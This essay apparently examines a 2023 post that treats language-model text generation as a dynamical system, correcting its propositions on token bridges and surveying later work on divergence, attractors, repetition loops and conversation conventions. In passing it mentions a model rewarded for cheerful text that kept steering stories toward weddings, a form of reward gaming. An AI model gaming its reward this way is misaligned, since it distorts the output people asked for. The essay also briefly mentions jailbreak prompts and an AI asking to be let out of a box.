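Both propositions are about token bridges, the sequences with a given first and last token. Jan K's examples of bridges from "cat" to "dog" are "cat and a dog", "cat with a dog" and "cat versus a dog". Jan K gives these a length of 3, counting the steps, but the second proposition counts the tokens, which would make the length 4. Here B is the number of tokens. The choice doesn't affect what happens as bridges get very long.

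A bridge has to be possible under the model's transition rule. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so any sequence that starts with "cat" and ends with "dog" is a bridge between them, including "cat cat cat dog". GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion four-token bridges from "cat" to "dog" and about 4 × 10^37 ten-token ones.

A model is non-degenerate if, for some fixed ε greater than 0, it never gives any token a probability above 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, no token's probability can exceed 99 percent, whatever the preceding text. A fair coin is non-degenerate, with ε = 0.5. The weather diary is not, because after a long enough run of sunny days its probability of another "sun" exceeds any limit below 1.

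### The first proposition

In January 2023 the post claimed that the probability of a bridge between any two end tokens always falls as the bridge gets longer, and tends to zero. It required the transition rule to be "non-degenerate" but did not define the word.

A reader who checked the mathematics in detail showed that longer bridges can be more probable than shorter ones. For example, a model will probably assign a higher probability to the bridge 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 than to the shorter bridge 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10. Adding 8 and 9 multiplies the probability by two factors below 1, but it makes the last step far more likely, and the proof had ignored the last step. Jan K replied that the group had meant a sequence that keeps growing, without a fixed last token.

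The claim that the probability tends to zero had a separate problem. Another commenter gave the counterexample of a coin that always lands on 0. Each zero has a probability of 1, so an endless run of zeros also has a probability of 1. Softmax never produces a probability of exactly 1, which excludes this example, but a further comment showed that the claim can still fail if the probabilities approach 1 quickly enough. For example, if the chance of another zero after n zeros is 1 − 1/n^1.001 for n ≥ 2, an endless run can still have a probability above zero.

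An exponent of 2 makes the effect easier to see. If we start at n = 2, the chances of another zero are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. Their running product goes 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and so on, and never drops below 1/2. With the commenter's exponent, the product levels off at about 10^−434 by our calculation, which is still positive. In general, an endless run has a positive probability exactly when the chances of leaving it add up to a finite number. The mathematician who complained a month later made the same comparison with infinite sums.

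For the self-reinforcing toy coin, by contrast, the chances of leaving a run of zeros are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These add up to infinity, so the probability of the run tends to zero, though slowly.

In the February version, Jan K defined non-degeneracy and claimed only that a text's probability falls, and tends to zero, as further tokens join the end. The proof takes two lines:

P[s̄] = P(s_1) × P(s_2 | s_1) × … × P(s_B | s_1, …, s_(B−1)) ≤ (1 − ε)^B

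(1 − ε)^B → 0 as B → ∞

Each new token multiplies the text's probability by at most 1 − ε, so the probability falls at every step. With ε = 0.1, a 100-token text has a probability of at most 0.00003. Jan K also allows a finite number of exceptions to the bound of 1 − ε, which doesn't affect the result.

Whether a real model is non-degenerate depends on its settings. A model with a limited context window has finitely many possible inputs. At a temperature above 0, softmax gives every token a probability below 1 on each input, so the highest probability across all inputs is also below 1. This is why one commenter thought the proposition held for models with a finite context.

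Jan K also appealed to the limited precision of computers, assuming that they round high probabilities to something below 1. But the common 32-bit format rounds any number within about 3 parts in 100 million of 1 to exactly 1. Discarding unlikely tokens can also raise a probability to 1, from a much lower starting value. If a looping model gives the next repetition a 95 percent chance and the program keeps only the top 90 percent of the probability, the repetition becomes certain.

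Another commenter asked whether Jan K meant the set of possible texts to be finite. If it is, "almost all" texts means nothing. If it is not, the condition may be too strong, because models grow more certain the more often a text repeats. The commenter wrongly called the set of repetitive texts uncountable, but it is infinite, so these texts can't be treated as a finite list of exceptions. Jan K had conceded in the post that a strong loop might break the condition.

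Even when the condition holds, the first proposition isn't specific to language, since it applies equally to dice, a fair coin and a program that types random letters. It also no longer concerns bridges, because it doesn't depend on where the text ends. It doesn't imply that a model is unlikely to get from "cat" to "dog" in 1,000 tokens, because there are a vast number of ways to do so, even though each one is improbable.

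### The second proposition

The second proposition concerns all these ways together. The chance that a model gets from "cat" to "dog" in B tokens is the sum of the probabilities of all the bridges of that length, and Jan K notes that the number of bridges grows exponentially. The post proposes a shortcut from statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of large systems by the statistics of their parts.

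The shortcut is called a large deviation principle. Large deviation theory studies how fast the probability of an unlikely event shrinks as a system grows. For example, the chance that at least three quarters of a fair coin's flips are heads is about 2 percent for 20 flips and about 3 in 10 million for 100. In long sequences, each extra flip reduces this chance by roughly 12 percent. The corresponding rate is 0.131, meaning that the natural logarithm of the probability, divided by the number of flips, tends to −0.131.

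Jan K looks for such a rate in the average action, which for a bridge s̄ of B tokens is

J(s̄) = −(1/B) × [ln P(s_1) + ln P(s_2 | s_1) + … + ln P(s_B | s_1, …, s_(B−1))]

The average action is the average improbability of a text's tokens on a logarithmic scale. Over the three sampled tokens alone, run A ("from her brother") averages 0.53 and run B ("blank except for") averages 0.91. The most probable bridge is the one with the lowest average action. The name comes from physics, where we can find the path of a thrown ball by comparing a quantity called the action across all possible paths.

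The second proposition, in its February form, is

lim (1/B) ln P(all bridges) = −lim min J

where both limits are for B → ∞ and the minimum is over all bridges of length B. For long bridges, this would make the total probability roughly exp(−B × min J), which is the probability of the single best bridge. Instead of adding up 10^37 bridges, a researcher would only have to find one. Jan K describes this as replacing a combinatorial problem with a control theory problem, and concedes that in the worst case finding the best bridge still means listing them all.

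### What was wrong with the January version

The first commenter had three objections to the equation in the January version. The left side took the limit as B goes to infinity, so B should not have appeared on the right side, but it did. The equation used a symbol that seemed to mean "proportional to", which the commenter didn't think Jan K could have intended. The left side took the first token as given, while the right side included the probability of getting that token, which might be tiny.

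Jan K accepted all three points. In the February version, both sides take the limit and include the first token's probability. Jan K admitted that talking about bridges may have been confusing, and planned to clean this up on returning to the post "in a month or so". The post has no later update.

### A fair coin as a test

The following test, which is not in the post, uses all bridges of B fair coin flips that start and end with 0. The two end flips each have a 1/2 chance of being 0, and the flips in between can be anything, so the total probability of these bridges is 1/4, whatever their length. Each bridge has a probability of 1/2^B, so its average action is ln 2, or 0.693.

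| Flips (B) | Number of bridges | Probability of each | Total probability | (1/B) ln of the total | −min J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 10 | 256 | 0.001 | 0.25 | −0.139 | −0.693 |
| 100 | 3 × 10^29 | 8 × 10^−31 | 0.25 | −0.014 | −0.693 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^300 | 9 × 10^−302 | 0.25 | −0.001 | −0.693 |

If the proposition is true, the last two columns should end up equal. They agree only at two flips, where there is a single bridge, and then diverge. At 100 flips, the shortcut gives a probability of 8 × 10^−31, while the true probability is one in four.

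### The faulty step

Jan K's proof begins correctly, by separating the best bridge from the rest. With J_min for the lowest average action, the total satisfies

(1/B) ln P(all bridges) = −J_min + (1/B) ln(1 + Σ exp(−B × (J − J_min)))

where the sum runs over all the other bridges. (The post has a minus sign before the second term, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) Jan K then reasons that every other bridge has a higher average action than the best one, so each exponential shrinks quickly to zero as B grows. The proof then drops the whole sum.

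Even if each exponential did shrink to zero, the sum might not, because the number of exponentials grows exponentially with B. For the fair coin, all bridges have the same average action, so every exponential equals 1 and the sum is 2^(B−2) − 1. The second term of the equation therefore tends to ln 2 and cancels the first.

The proof can fail even when no bridges tie exactly for the best place. For a coin with a fixed 75 percent chance of landing on 0, the single best bridge from 0 to 0 is the run of all zeros, with an average action of 0.288. Changing one zero in the middle to a one makes the bridge exactly three times less probable, however long it is. The gap in average action shrinks as B grows, but the proof multiplies it by B, so the exponential for this bridge stays at 1/3. There are B − 2 such bridges, and many more with two or more ones. Together with the 1 for the best bridge, their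 exponentials add up to (4/3)^(B−2). The logarithm of 4/3 is 0.288, so the second term again cancels the first. The true total probability is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56 percent, at every length.

The missing term is what physicists call entropy, which measures how many arrangements a system can be in. The average action corresponds to energy. In statistical mechanics, a high-energy state can be common if there are enough ways to produce it, so the lowest-energy state is not always the most common.

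### Why it fails for every non-degenerate model

The same failure occurs in every non-degenerate model, not only in coins. Suppose a model has N tokens and a given first token has probability q, which must be above zero. At every length B, the total probabilities of the bridges from that token to each of the N possible last tokens add up to q, so at least one last token has a share of q/N or more. This token may differ from one length to the next, but since there are only N of them, at least one must have such a share at infinitely many lengths.

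For that token, the left side of the proposition is at least (1/B) ln(q/N) at those lengths. This bound tends to 0, so the left side can't converge to a negative number. On the right side, non-degeneracy ensures that every bridge has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^B, so the lowest average action is at least −ln(1 − ε). The right side is therefore at most ln(1 − ε), which is negative (about −0.105 when ε = 0.1), so the two sides can't be equal.

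Every non-degenerate model therefore violates the second proposition for at least one last token, so the condition that Jan K added to make the first proposition true also makes the second one false.

The proposition fails for every pair of tokens in an ordinary model with a full context window, softmax sampling and a temperature above 0. Zekri and colleagues showed that each window in such a model has a fixed long-run frequency. Each token therefore has one too, so the chance that the text ends on a given token levels off as the text grows instead of shrinking.

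### How close the commenters came

The first commenter came close to this counterexample in January. After listing the three problems, the commenter guessed that Jan K might mean that the total probability of all bridges is not much higher than that of the most likely one. This seemed false to the commenter for language models, who suggested imagining bridges of length 1,000 from "the" to "the". "The" is common enough that it is quite likely to appear at any given position, but any particular text of 1,000 tokens is extremely unlikely.

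The reader who had found the counting-list example also argued that knowing a text begins with "This" is almost no help in predicting its thousandth token, so the chance of ending on a given token should settle at that token's overall frequency. So the reader took the January proposition to imply that the probability of the most likely sequence falls only in proportion to 1/B. The reader doubted this, but thought that if it were true, the most likely sequence would probably be something silly like "this this this". The self-reinforcing coin's most likely sequences do repeat a single outcome. A linguist who read the exchange also thought the proposition shouldn't hold for a good model of language.

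Jan K replied that janus had had the same intuition, and that when two tokens are far apart, all the bridges between them end up with about the same "cost", so only the last token's overall frequency matters. This is a fair description of long texts, but it undermines the proposition, because the total probability then depends on the number of bridges, which the later proof leaves out. The reader asked why the correction for length should grow only in proportion to B, and noted that some systems need an exponential one. The fair coin is such a system, because the total probability is 2^(B−2) times the probability of the best bridge.

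These objections all concerned the January version. No comment under the post appears to apply them to the February version or identify the faulty step in its proof. Jan K hoped the new version was "more complete and less wrong" but would not have been shocked to find mistakes in it.

### Why the coin graph looked like confirmation

After the proof, Jan K presents a graph of the ada coin and concludes that the probability of the most likely sequence scales as the proposition predicts. But the graph plots the probability that a sequence ends in a particular digit, whatever its first digit. The self-reinforcing toy coin shows how such a graph could appear to support the proposition.

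At every length, half of the toy coin's sequences end in 0, so the left side of the equation is −(ln 2)/B, which tends to 0. The most likely of these sequences is all zeros, with probability 1/(B+1). Its average action is ln(B+1)/B, which also tends to 0, so the proposition is true for this coin. The general argument doesn't rule this out, because the coin's confidence approaches 1, which makes it degenerate. A fair coin has the same left side but a different right side.

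| Flips (B) | (1/B) ln P(ends in 0), both coins | −min J, self-reinforcing coin | −min J, fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.139 | −0.358 | −0.693 |
| 10 | −0.069 | −0.240 | −0.693 |
| 20 | −0.035 | −0.152 | −0.693 |
| 100 | −0.007 | −0.046 | −0.693 |

On a graph, the first two curves would appear to agree because both rise towards zero, but a proposition that only equates zero with zero doesn't help estimate a probability. At 20 flips, the shortcut gives the toy coin a 5 percent chance of ending in 0, when the true chance is 50 percent. Any coin that settles into long runs would produce a similar graph. A real model's confidence probably levels off below 1, as it did in the measurements by Xu and colleagues. The proposition would then be false for ada too, but if the model repeated itself with a probability of 99.9 percent, the two sides would differ by only 0.001 in the limit, which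 no graph of short sequences could show. The post had used the fair coin for comparison earlier, and adding it to this graph would have revealed the problem.

### When an exponential rate is useful

Jan K encourages readers to try other events, such as "at least two times heads" or "tails in the third position". For a fair coin, neither probability decays exponentially with the length of the sequence. The chance of at least two heads rises towards 1 as the sequence gets longer, and the chance of tails on the third flip is always 1/2.

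A rate is informative when an event becomes exponentially less likely as the text gets longer. This usually requires the event to constrain the whole text, as a requirement for 75 percent heads does, and not just a few positions. Even then, the lowest average action is generally the wrong rate. Every sequence of fair flips has an average action of 0.693, but the rate for at least 75 percent heads is 0.131. The difference, 0.562, arises because many sequences meet the requirement. For 100 flips, the rate of 0.131 gives a probability of 2 × 10^−6, about seven times the true value. The average action gives 8 × 10^−31, too small by more than 23 orders of magnitude.

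The shortcut works if the number of sequences competing with the best one grows more slowly than exponentially. The simplest case is an event that consists of a single sequence, such as a model repeating one token without a break. If each repetition has a 95 percent chance, the rate is 0.051, and a run of 100 has a probability of about 0.6 percent.

It also works if the length stays fixed and the temperature falls towards 0. The number of bridges then stays the same, but each difference between their scores has a larger effect on their probabilities. If two bridges differ by 1 in total score, for example, the better one is roughly 2.7 times as probable at temperature 1 and 22,000 times as probable at temperature 0.1. At low enough temperatures, the best bridge accounts for nearly all of the total, so finding it can replace the sum. This is a standard kind of large deviation result, but it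 applies to nearly deterministic text of a fixed length, not to the long texts that the group wanted to study.

Jan K says people might particularly care about certain tokens, such as the marker that ends a text or the phrase "let me out of the box". For these, a better candidate for a rate is the chance that the text has not ended, or the phrase has not appeared, after B tokens, rather than the chance that it appears at exactly position B. If the end marker has a 1 percent chance at every step, the chance that the text is still going shrinks by 1 percent per token, to about 37 percent after 100 tokens and 0.004 percent after 1,000. Many different texts could still be going at that point, so the probability of the most likely one would give the wrong rate. The rate has to be calculated from the chance of ending at each step, which researchers can read from the model's probabilities as it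 generates.

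## Were divergence, attractors and loops ever measured?

The seminar group did not measure divergence, attractors or loops. After the two propositions, the 2023 post moves from tokens to meaning and defines a Lyapunov exponent and three kinds of sequence: attractor, chaotic and absorbing. Jan K gives examples of each but no numbers, and leaves the estimates to readers. Other researchers have since published measurements of similar things, mostly from 2025 onwards and using their own definitions.

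### From tokens to meaning

The propositions deal only with tokens, but two texts can mean much the same thing without sharing a token, as "The letter was blank" and "Nobody had written anything on it" do. Jan K says that people mostly care about meaning, and so introduces a function μ, which maps a text to a point in a space of meanings, M, and a function δ, which gives the distance between two points in M.

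Philosophers of language have argued for over a century about what μ should be. In a footnote, Jan K describes the early proposals of Frege, Russell and the young Wittgenstein, in which a sentence works like a formula that picks out something in the world. This view has trouble with commands such as "Run!", and with "The current king of France is bald", because France has no king. Jan K answers that the sentence about the king refers to a pattern of activity in somebody's brain. Such a pattern is physical but not simple, and no theory of this kind comes with a program that computes μ.

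Jan K therefore suggests using sentence_transformers, a popular Python package that turns a text into a list of numbers. Its models learn to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A common choice for δ is the cosine distance between two lists x and y:

δ(x, y) = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine distance is 0 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The distance between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.2. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.

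According to a footnote, this approach may be circular. The embedding model is a neural network trained on text, so it may share some tendencies of the model whose output it measures.

Jan K adds that if μ is well-behaved, one can carry the distance back to the token sequences and carry the states, trajectories and sampling over to the space of meanings. Carrying the distance back is easy, since the distance between two texts can be the distance between their embeddings. Carrying the rest over requires much more, because two texts with the same embedding would also need the same odds for the meaning of what comes next. A contract clause and a text message that explains it in plain words mean nearly the same thing, but the contract probably continues with another clause and the message with a question. One commenter expected the law of motion to be simpler in the right space of meanings than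 for tokens, which would be a good reason for the move if such a space can be found.

### The definitions

A Lyapunov exponent describes what happens to a small difference over time. Suppose two starting points are very close together and the same law carries both forward. If λ is the exponent, the distance between them after n steps is roughly

d(n) ≈ d(0) × e^(λn)

This is the standard formula, as in *Lyapunov exponents*, a chapter of a textbook on chaos. If λ is positive, the two trajectories separate. If it is negative, they come together, and according to LibreTexts' *Lyapunov Exponent* the system eventually settles into a repeating path. For generated text, d(n) is the distance in meaning after the model has added n tokens to each of two texts:

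d(n) = δ(μ(ψ^(n)(s̄)), μ(ψ^(n)(s̄′)))

Here s̄ is the original text, s̄′ is a slightly altered version, and ψ^(n) is n turns of the evolution operator.

The Lyapunov time is conventionally 1/λ, the number of steps in which the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of about 2.7. If λ is 0.1 per token, it is 10 tokens. Jan K describes it as the time the trajectories take to become uncorrelated, which is usually longer and depends on how close they were at the start. With the same λ, trajectories that start 0.01 apart take about 46 tokens to reach a distance of 1.

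The exponent is supposed to express how fast a language model "loses track of" its original input. Jan K ranks three prompts by it without measuring any of them. The opening of a Shakespeare poem ranks lowest, presumably because a model that has memorised the poem will recite it even if the prompt contains a small mistake. "Good evening, this is the 9 o'clock" ranks second, since it leads to a news programme but the news could be anything. A prompt that asks for a story based on a pseudorandom seed, a string of arbitrary characters, ranks highest, since a different seed can produce an entirely different story.

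The other three concepts build on the exponent or on the distance:

| Concept | Meaning | Examples in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Attractor sequence | Small changes to the text lead to much the same continuation | Paraphrased instructions; ChatGPT's "I am a language model trained by OpenAI" in reply to jailbreaks; inescapable wedding parties |
| Chaotic sequence | Small changes can lead to very different continuations | Prophecies; the Loom multiverse; a story based on a seed |
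| Absorbing sequence | The continuation stays close to the text and cannot easily escape from it | A token repeated many times in the prompt; the semiotic coin |

The wedding parties are a reference to an OpenAI model that developers had rewarded for cheerful text and that kept steering its stories towards weddings. Jan K defines an attractor sequence relative to a trajectory and requires it to have a negative Lyapunov exponent. A chaotic sequence is defined the same way, except that its exponent must be positive.

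A commenter objected to Jan K's parallel between attractors and chaotic sequences. An attractor is an ending that many texts reach, so it makes sense to look for its special properties in the last part of a sequence. Whatever makes a text chaotic should be at the beginning, before the continuations diverge. The commenter suggested calling a sequence chaotic when its exponent is high. This definition is better, and it fits the example of the seed, which appears in the prompt.

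The definition of an absorbing sequence is too strict because its condition has to hold for any completion. Under softmax, every text has possible completions that move far away from it, so no text from an ordinary model is absorbing unless the allowed distance is so large that it excludes nothing. A usable definition would require only that completions probably stay close to the text for a certain number of tokens.

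### Obstacles to measuring an exponent

To measure λ, an experimenter must first choose an embedding model, and the result may depend on the choice. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, write that there is "no canonical distance measure" for such spaces and use several. The experimenter must also decide how much of the text to embed. If the embedding covers the whole text, a long shared continuation makes the original difference look smaller, even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Embedding only the most recent tokens avoids this, but the result then depends on how many are used.

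The next problem is making a small enough change. The mathematical exponent concerns arbitrarily small differences, whereas the smallest possible change to a text is one token. Replacing "phoned" with "called" hardly matters, though inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a paragraph. Jaca and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which lets them control the size of the change. But the altered prompt corresponds to no text, so no user could type it.

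Distances in meaning also have an upper limit, so they can't grow exponentially for long. Suppose two prompts start 0.05 apart, unrelated texts are typically 0.8 apart, and the exponent is 0.1 per token. The distance reaches 0.8 after about 28 tokens and then stops growing. A researcher who compared only the starting distance with the distance after 200 tokens would calculate an exponent of 0.014, about a seventh of the true value.

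Physicists have the same difficulty, and their standard remedy is to move the second trajectory back close to the first before the separation gets large, then continue measuring. With text, there may be nothing close enough to move to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chaos*, scientists in practice average exponents measured over finite times, which do not agree with the exponent in the theory. For text, the finite time may be a few dozen tokens.

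### Separating chance from sensitivity

The two kinds of simulation Jan K suggested, with different random draws or with slightly altered prompts, measure different things. Running one prompt with different random draws shows how widely its continuations vary. A Lyapunov exponent should show how much of the difference between continuations comes from changing the prompt.

This example uses invented numbers. Prompt A is "The letter was late", prompt B is "The letter came late" and prompt C is "The letter was stolen". Each continues as either a love story or a police report. The chance of a love story is 70 percent for A, 60 percent for B and 5 percent for C. Two texts of the same kind are 0.2 apart in meaning, and two texts of different kinds are 0.8 apart.

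| Prompts compared | Chance that the two texts differ in kind | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 42% | 0.452 |
| B and B | 48% | 0.488 |
| A and B | 46% | 0.476 |
| C and C | 9.5% | 0.257 |
| A and C | 68% | 0.608 |

If A and B start 0.02 apart and average 0.476 apart after 50 tokens, the formula gives a positive exponent of about 0.06. This is weak evidence of chaos, because two runs from the same prompt (A with A, or B with B) average 0.470 apart. The change of wording therefore accounts for only 0.006 of the distance. For A and C, the same-prompt average is about 0.355, and the change of wording accounts for 0.25.

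One of Jan K's own examples has this problem. The branches of the Loom multiverse start from exactly the same text, so there is no initial difference for the exponent to measure. They differ because sampling is random.

An experimenter can remove the effect of chance by using temperature 0, but then sees only one continuation of each prompt. The experimenter can also use the same random numbers for both prompts. If one random number decides the kind of text and a low number means a love story, A and B produce different kinds only when the number falls between 0.6 and 0.7. That happens 10 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when the random numbers are independent.

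An experimenter who can read the model's probabilities can also compare them directly. With the self-reinforcing toy coin, each later flip has a 2/3 chance of being 0 if the first flip was 0, and a 1/3 chance if it was 1, however far ahead the flip is. The gap between these chances stays constant, so the exponent is zero on this measure. With a fixed-bias coin, there is no gap after the first flip. Yet for both coins, two sequences with the same start soon look different.

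Zekri and colleagues proved that a prompt's influence eventually fades in an ordinary model with a full context window, so by this measure no prompt is chaotic in the long run. Texts can still diverge for a while first, so a claim that a prompt is chaotic needs to include the number of tokens it covers.

### Divergence after a small change

The study closest to what Jan K had in mind is by Jaca and colleagues, physicists in Budapest who examined how models write out their reasoning. They added random changes of a fixed size to the numbers that represent a prompt, then let the model continue each version without sampling noise. At each step, they compared the versions' internal activations for the newest token. Their measures included cosine distance and others that compare whole stretches of a trajectory, one of which allows for two runs making the same moves at different speeds.

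They found strong sensitivity to the starting point, and the result was consistent across the distance measures. The trajectories stayed within a limited region but separated in intermittent jumps. Some jumps are expected because the output consists of tokens. At temperature 0, a tiny change has no effect on the text until it reverses a near-tie, for example between tokens with scores of 2.00 and 1.99. After that, the two runs continue from different texts. Exponential growth describes this pattern poorly, even if the sensitivity is real.

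Jaca and colleagues treat the prompt as an initial condition and the generated text as a trajectory, much as the 2023 post does. They don't mention the post or janus in their review of previous work. They mainly track the model's activations, whereas the post embeds the finished text with a separate model.

Other researchers have estimated exponents inside the network, with layers as the steps. A layer is one of the stages a text passes through before the model gives its next-token probabilities. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "quasi-Lyapunov" exponent, which is positive if a small difference at one layer becomes a large one at a later layer. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found that training makes each layer of the open Pythia models stretch small differences more. This could partly explain why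 texts diverge, but it doesn't show how fast they diverge, because all of it happens while the model chooses a single token. Farid also points out that a network has only between 6 and about 100 layers, so the long-run exponent has no meaning there.

The most precise number comes from a loop that feeds back a blend of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of drawing one token, so it doesn't generate ordinary text. Farid notes that this makes generation continuous and deterministic, so standard mathematical tools can handle it. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports on such a loop in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with a steering push applied to its activations in a direction associated with hostility. The largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.091 per step, so a tiny difference would double about every eight steps.

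For all 2,000 steps of that run, the most probable token followed the same meaningless cycle of seven tokens. The probabilities varied chaotically, but the text a reader would see repeated exactly. The post's definition compares the meanings of texts, so two such runs at the same point in the cycle would be zero apart. The experiment shows that a language model's feedback loop can be chaotic in the strict mathematical sense, but it gives little evidence about whether stories diverge.

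### Cycles in repeated paraphrasing

The best evidence for attractors comes from a different task, repeated paraphrasing. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), open and commercial models paraphrased a human-written text, then paraphrased their own paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. Although there are many ways to say the same thing, the models settled on a few recurring versions. They typically alternated between two, so each paraphrase closely resembled the one two rounds earlier.

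The cycles appeared with different models, prompts and lengths of text. Changing the sampling settings, or switching prompts or models partway through, disturbed them only slightly. Making such changes is a stricter test for an attractor than showing that a text repeats, because an attractor should pull the system back afterwards.

Each paraphrase replaces the one before it, so the text can return to an earlier state, which a growing text can't do. Paraphrasing therefore fits dynamical systems theory much better than ordinary generation does, and the study takes the terms "fixed point" and "limit cycle" from that theory. The post's measure would probably miss these cycles because they are in the wording. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original, so its embedding barely changes. Jan K's example of paraphrased instructions concerned a different question, whether a model gives the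 same answer when a person rephrases the request.

### Two models in conversation

In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card, a document about capabilities and safety, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It reported that two copies of Claude talking together without a task tended to drift towards discussing consciousness, and then towards gratitude and spiritual themes. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The name became popular, but it describes a theme that came up in many conversations, and Anthropic attached no distance or exponent to it.

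*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports a cruder kind of convergence. Pairs of models started from a given sentence and talked for 25 turns, with each model speaking once per turn. The conversations stayed coherent for several steps, but in most of them the models then began repeating each other in near-identical sentences and continued until the end. A minority never converged. The conversations also drifted far from their starting subject.

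This resembles the self-reinforcing repetition that Xu and colleagues measured in a single model, since one model's dull sentence enters the other's context, where it is easy to copy. It also fits the post's description of an absorbing sequence better than its description of an attractor. To show an attractor, the researchers would have to check whether different opening sentences lead to similar endings.

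Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, came closer to such a check. They had seven models debate 20 controversial topics, either against copies of themselves or against one another, and tracked the models' representations, style and positions. They define an attractor as a stable set of behaviours that conversations settle into whatever the topic. In debates between copies of one model, they found attractors specific to that model.

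In the mixed debates, Claude Haiku strongly drew its partners toward its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. This suggests that a model's attractor can be strong enough to affect text that another model writes.

It is striking that the behaviour still converged when the topic changed, because that change is much larger than the small ones in the post's definition. But Jan K's attractor is a particular token sequence, while Ko and Geiping's is a style of speaking, which two debates can share and still end with quite different words. The models in these studies are also mostly chat assistants, whose further training gives them a consistent voice, so the results don't show that a base model would have attractors of the same kind.

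### Escaping from a loop

Farid measured how hard it is to get out of a repetition loop. This is the closest later work to the idea of an absorbing sequence, but it examines how long a text takes to escape rather than whether it can. Farid, the sole author, ran the experiments on a laptop with small open models, GPT-2 and the Pythia family, and used an AI assistant to write and run the code. Farid doesn't mention the simulator writers in the paragraph on related work.

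The analysis starts from the gap Δ between the scores of the repeated token and its best competitor. Under softmax, the competitor is e^(−Δ/T) times as probable as the repeated token, where T is the temperature. This has the same form as the Arrhenius law, which describes how often molecules have enough energy to get over a barrier and react, with Δ as the barrier. With a gap of 7 (an invented figure) and only one competitor, the chance of leaving the loop is about 1 in 1,100 per token at temperature 1 and 1 in 1.2 million at temperature 0.5.

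To have a good chance of escaping within N tokens, a model needs N × e^(−Δ/T) to be about 1, so T ≈ Δ / ln N. With the same gap, it needs a temperature of about 1.5 to escape within 100 tokens, 1.0 within 1,000 and 0.76 within 10,000. Farid found this dependence on 1/ln N in GPT-2 and Pythia, and also found that larger models need a higher temperature to escape the same kind of loop.

The barrier to leaving a loop rises as the loop continues, then levels off. Because it levels off, the chances of leaving at each repetition add up to infinity, so the model will eventually leave at any temperature T above 0, though perhaps only after millions of tokens. If the barrier instead kept growing as c × ln n after n repetitions, for some constant c, the chance of leaving at that point would be roughly n^(−c/T). These chances add up to a finite number only if c is greater than T, and in that case the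 model might never leave.

Text can leave a loop for one token without recovering. Farid tested three ways of breaking loops in GPT-2: raising the temperature when a loop began, deleting the text back to the start of the loop, and continually adjusting the temperature. All three removed exact repetitions, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid attributes this to the loop being stored in the context, whereas these methods act on the randomness. This is more convincing for the temperature changes than for the deletions, which also change the context.

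The same paper describes a case closer to what Jan K called a semantic loop. Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, attempted school mathematics problems with a fixed limit on how much it could write. Its accuracy was highest at a temperature of 0.6, the developer's recommended setting. At lower temperatures, the model kept reworking the same step until it reached the limit.

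## Do conversation rules and plot conventions act as laws of generated text?

Conversation rules and plot conventions probably influence generated text, since they influence the human text that models learn from, but they are too loose to count as laws. In footnotes to the 2023 post, Jan K proposed Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, Chekhov's gun, and dramatic tension and tragedy as rough laws, and warned about what the psychologist Paul Meehl called the crud factor. The seminar group tested none of them. Researchers have since tested plot conventions on chat-trained models and found, for instance, that the models' stories are easier to predict than those of professional authors.

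### Two bottles of wine

The philosopher Grice proposed that people in conversation generally follow four maxims. They give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), avoid saying what they believe is false or lack good evidence for (quality), stay relevant (relation), and are clear, brief and orderly (manner). Listeners expect this cooperation, so they can work out more than the words state. For example, someone who says "I'm cold" may well be asking someone to close the window.

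Jan K suggested using the maxims to predict how a model will continue a prompt. If the prompt mentions two bottles of wine on a table, the model is unlikely to write later that there are three. Readers take "two" to mean exactly two because a cooperative writer would have mentioned all three, even though a table with three bottles also has two. Likewise, if a trusted friend in the prompt says it is raining, the model is unlikely to continue with dry weather, which Jan K attributes to the maxim of quality.

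Both predictions are plausible, but neither is good evidence that generated text follows Grice's maxims. A model that tends to repeat numbers would also keep the bottles at two. A better test would change only what the maxim implies. Readers of "Some of the guests had left" assume that others stayed, but readers of "At least some of the guests had left" don't. A model whose text follows the maxim of quantity should describe an empty house less often after the first opening than after the second.

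Asking a model whether any guests are still there tests whether it can judge what a sentence implies. The continuations instead test whether the model's own text is consistent with that implication, so a model could pass either test and fail the other.

Jan K called the maxims rules of thumb with exceptions, such as a con artist who profits from being unclear, and would have preferred not to rely on them where safety is at stake. A law can have exceptions if their probability is known. Physicists can't predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but they know its chance of decaying within an hour. The post gives no probabilities for any of the maxims.

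### An experiment for Chekhov's gun

The playwright Anton Chekhov advised that a pistol on the wall in the first act should go off in the next. Jan K connects this advice to the maxim of relation, since the advice requires everything in a story to be relevant to the plot. The two wine bottles should therefore matter at some point, and a user could mention them in a prompt to steer the story towards, say, a quarrel between two characters.

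A simple experiment could have refuted this. The experimenter writes pairs of story openings that differ only in whether they mention an object, and a model finishes each story many times. Readers who haven't seen the openings then record whether the object merely appears again or actually changes what happens. For a human baseline, people finish the same openings. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

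| Who finished the story | Bottles in the opening? | Bottles appear later, per 100 stories | Bottles change the plot, per 100 stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | 70 | 12 |
| Model | No | 9 | 3 |
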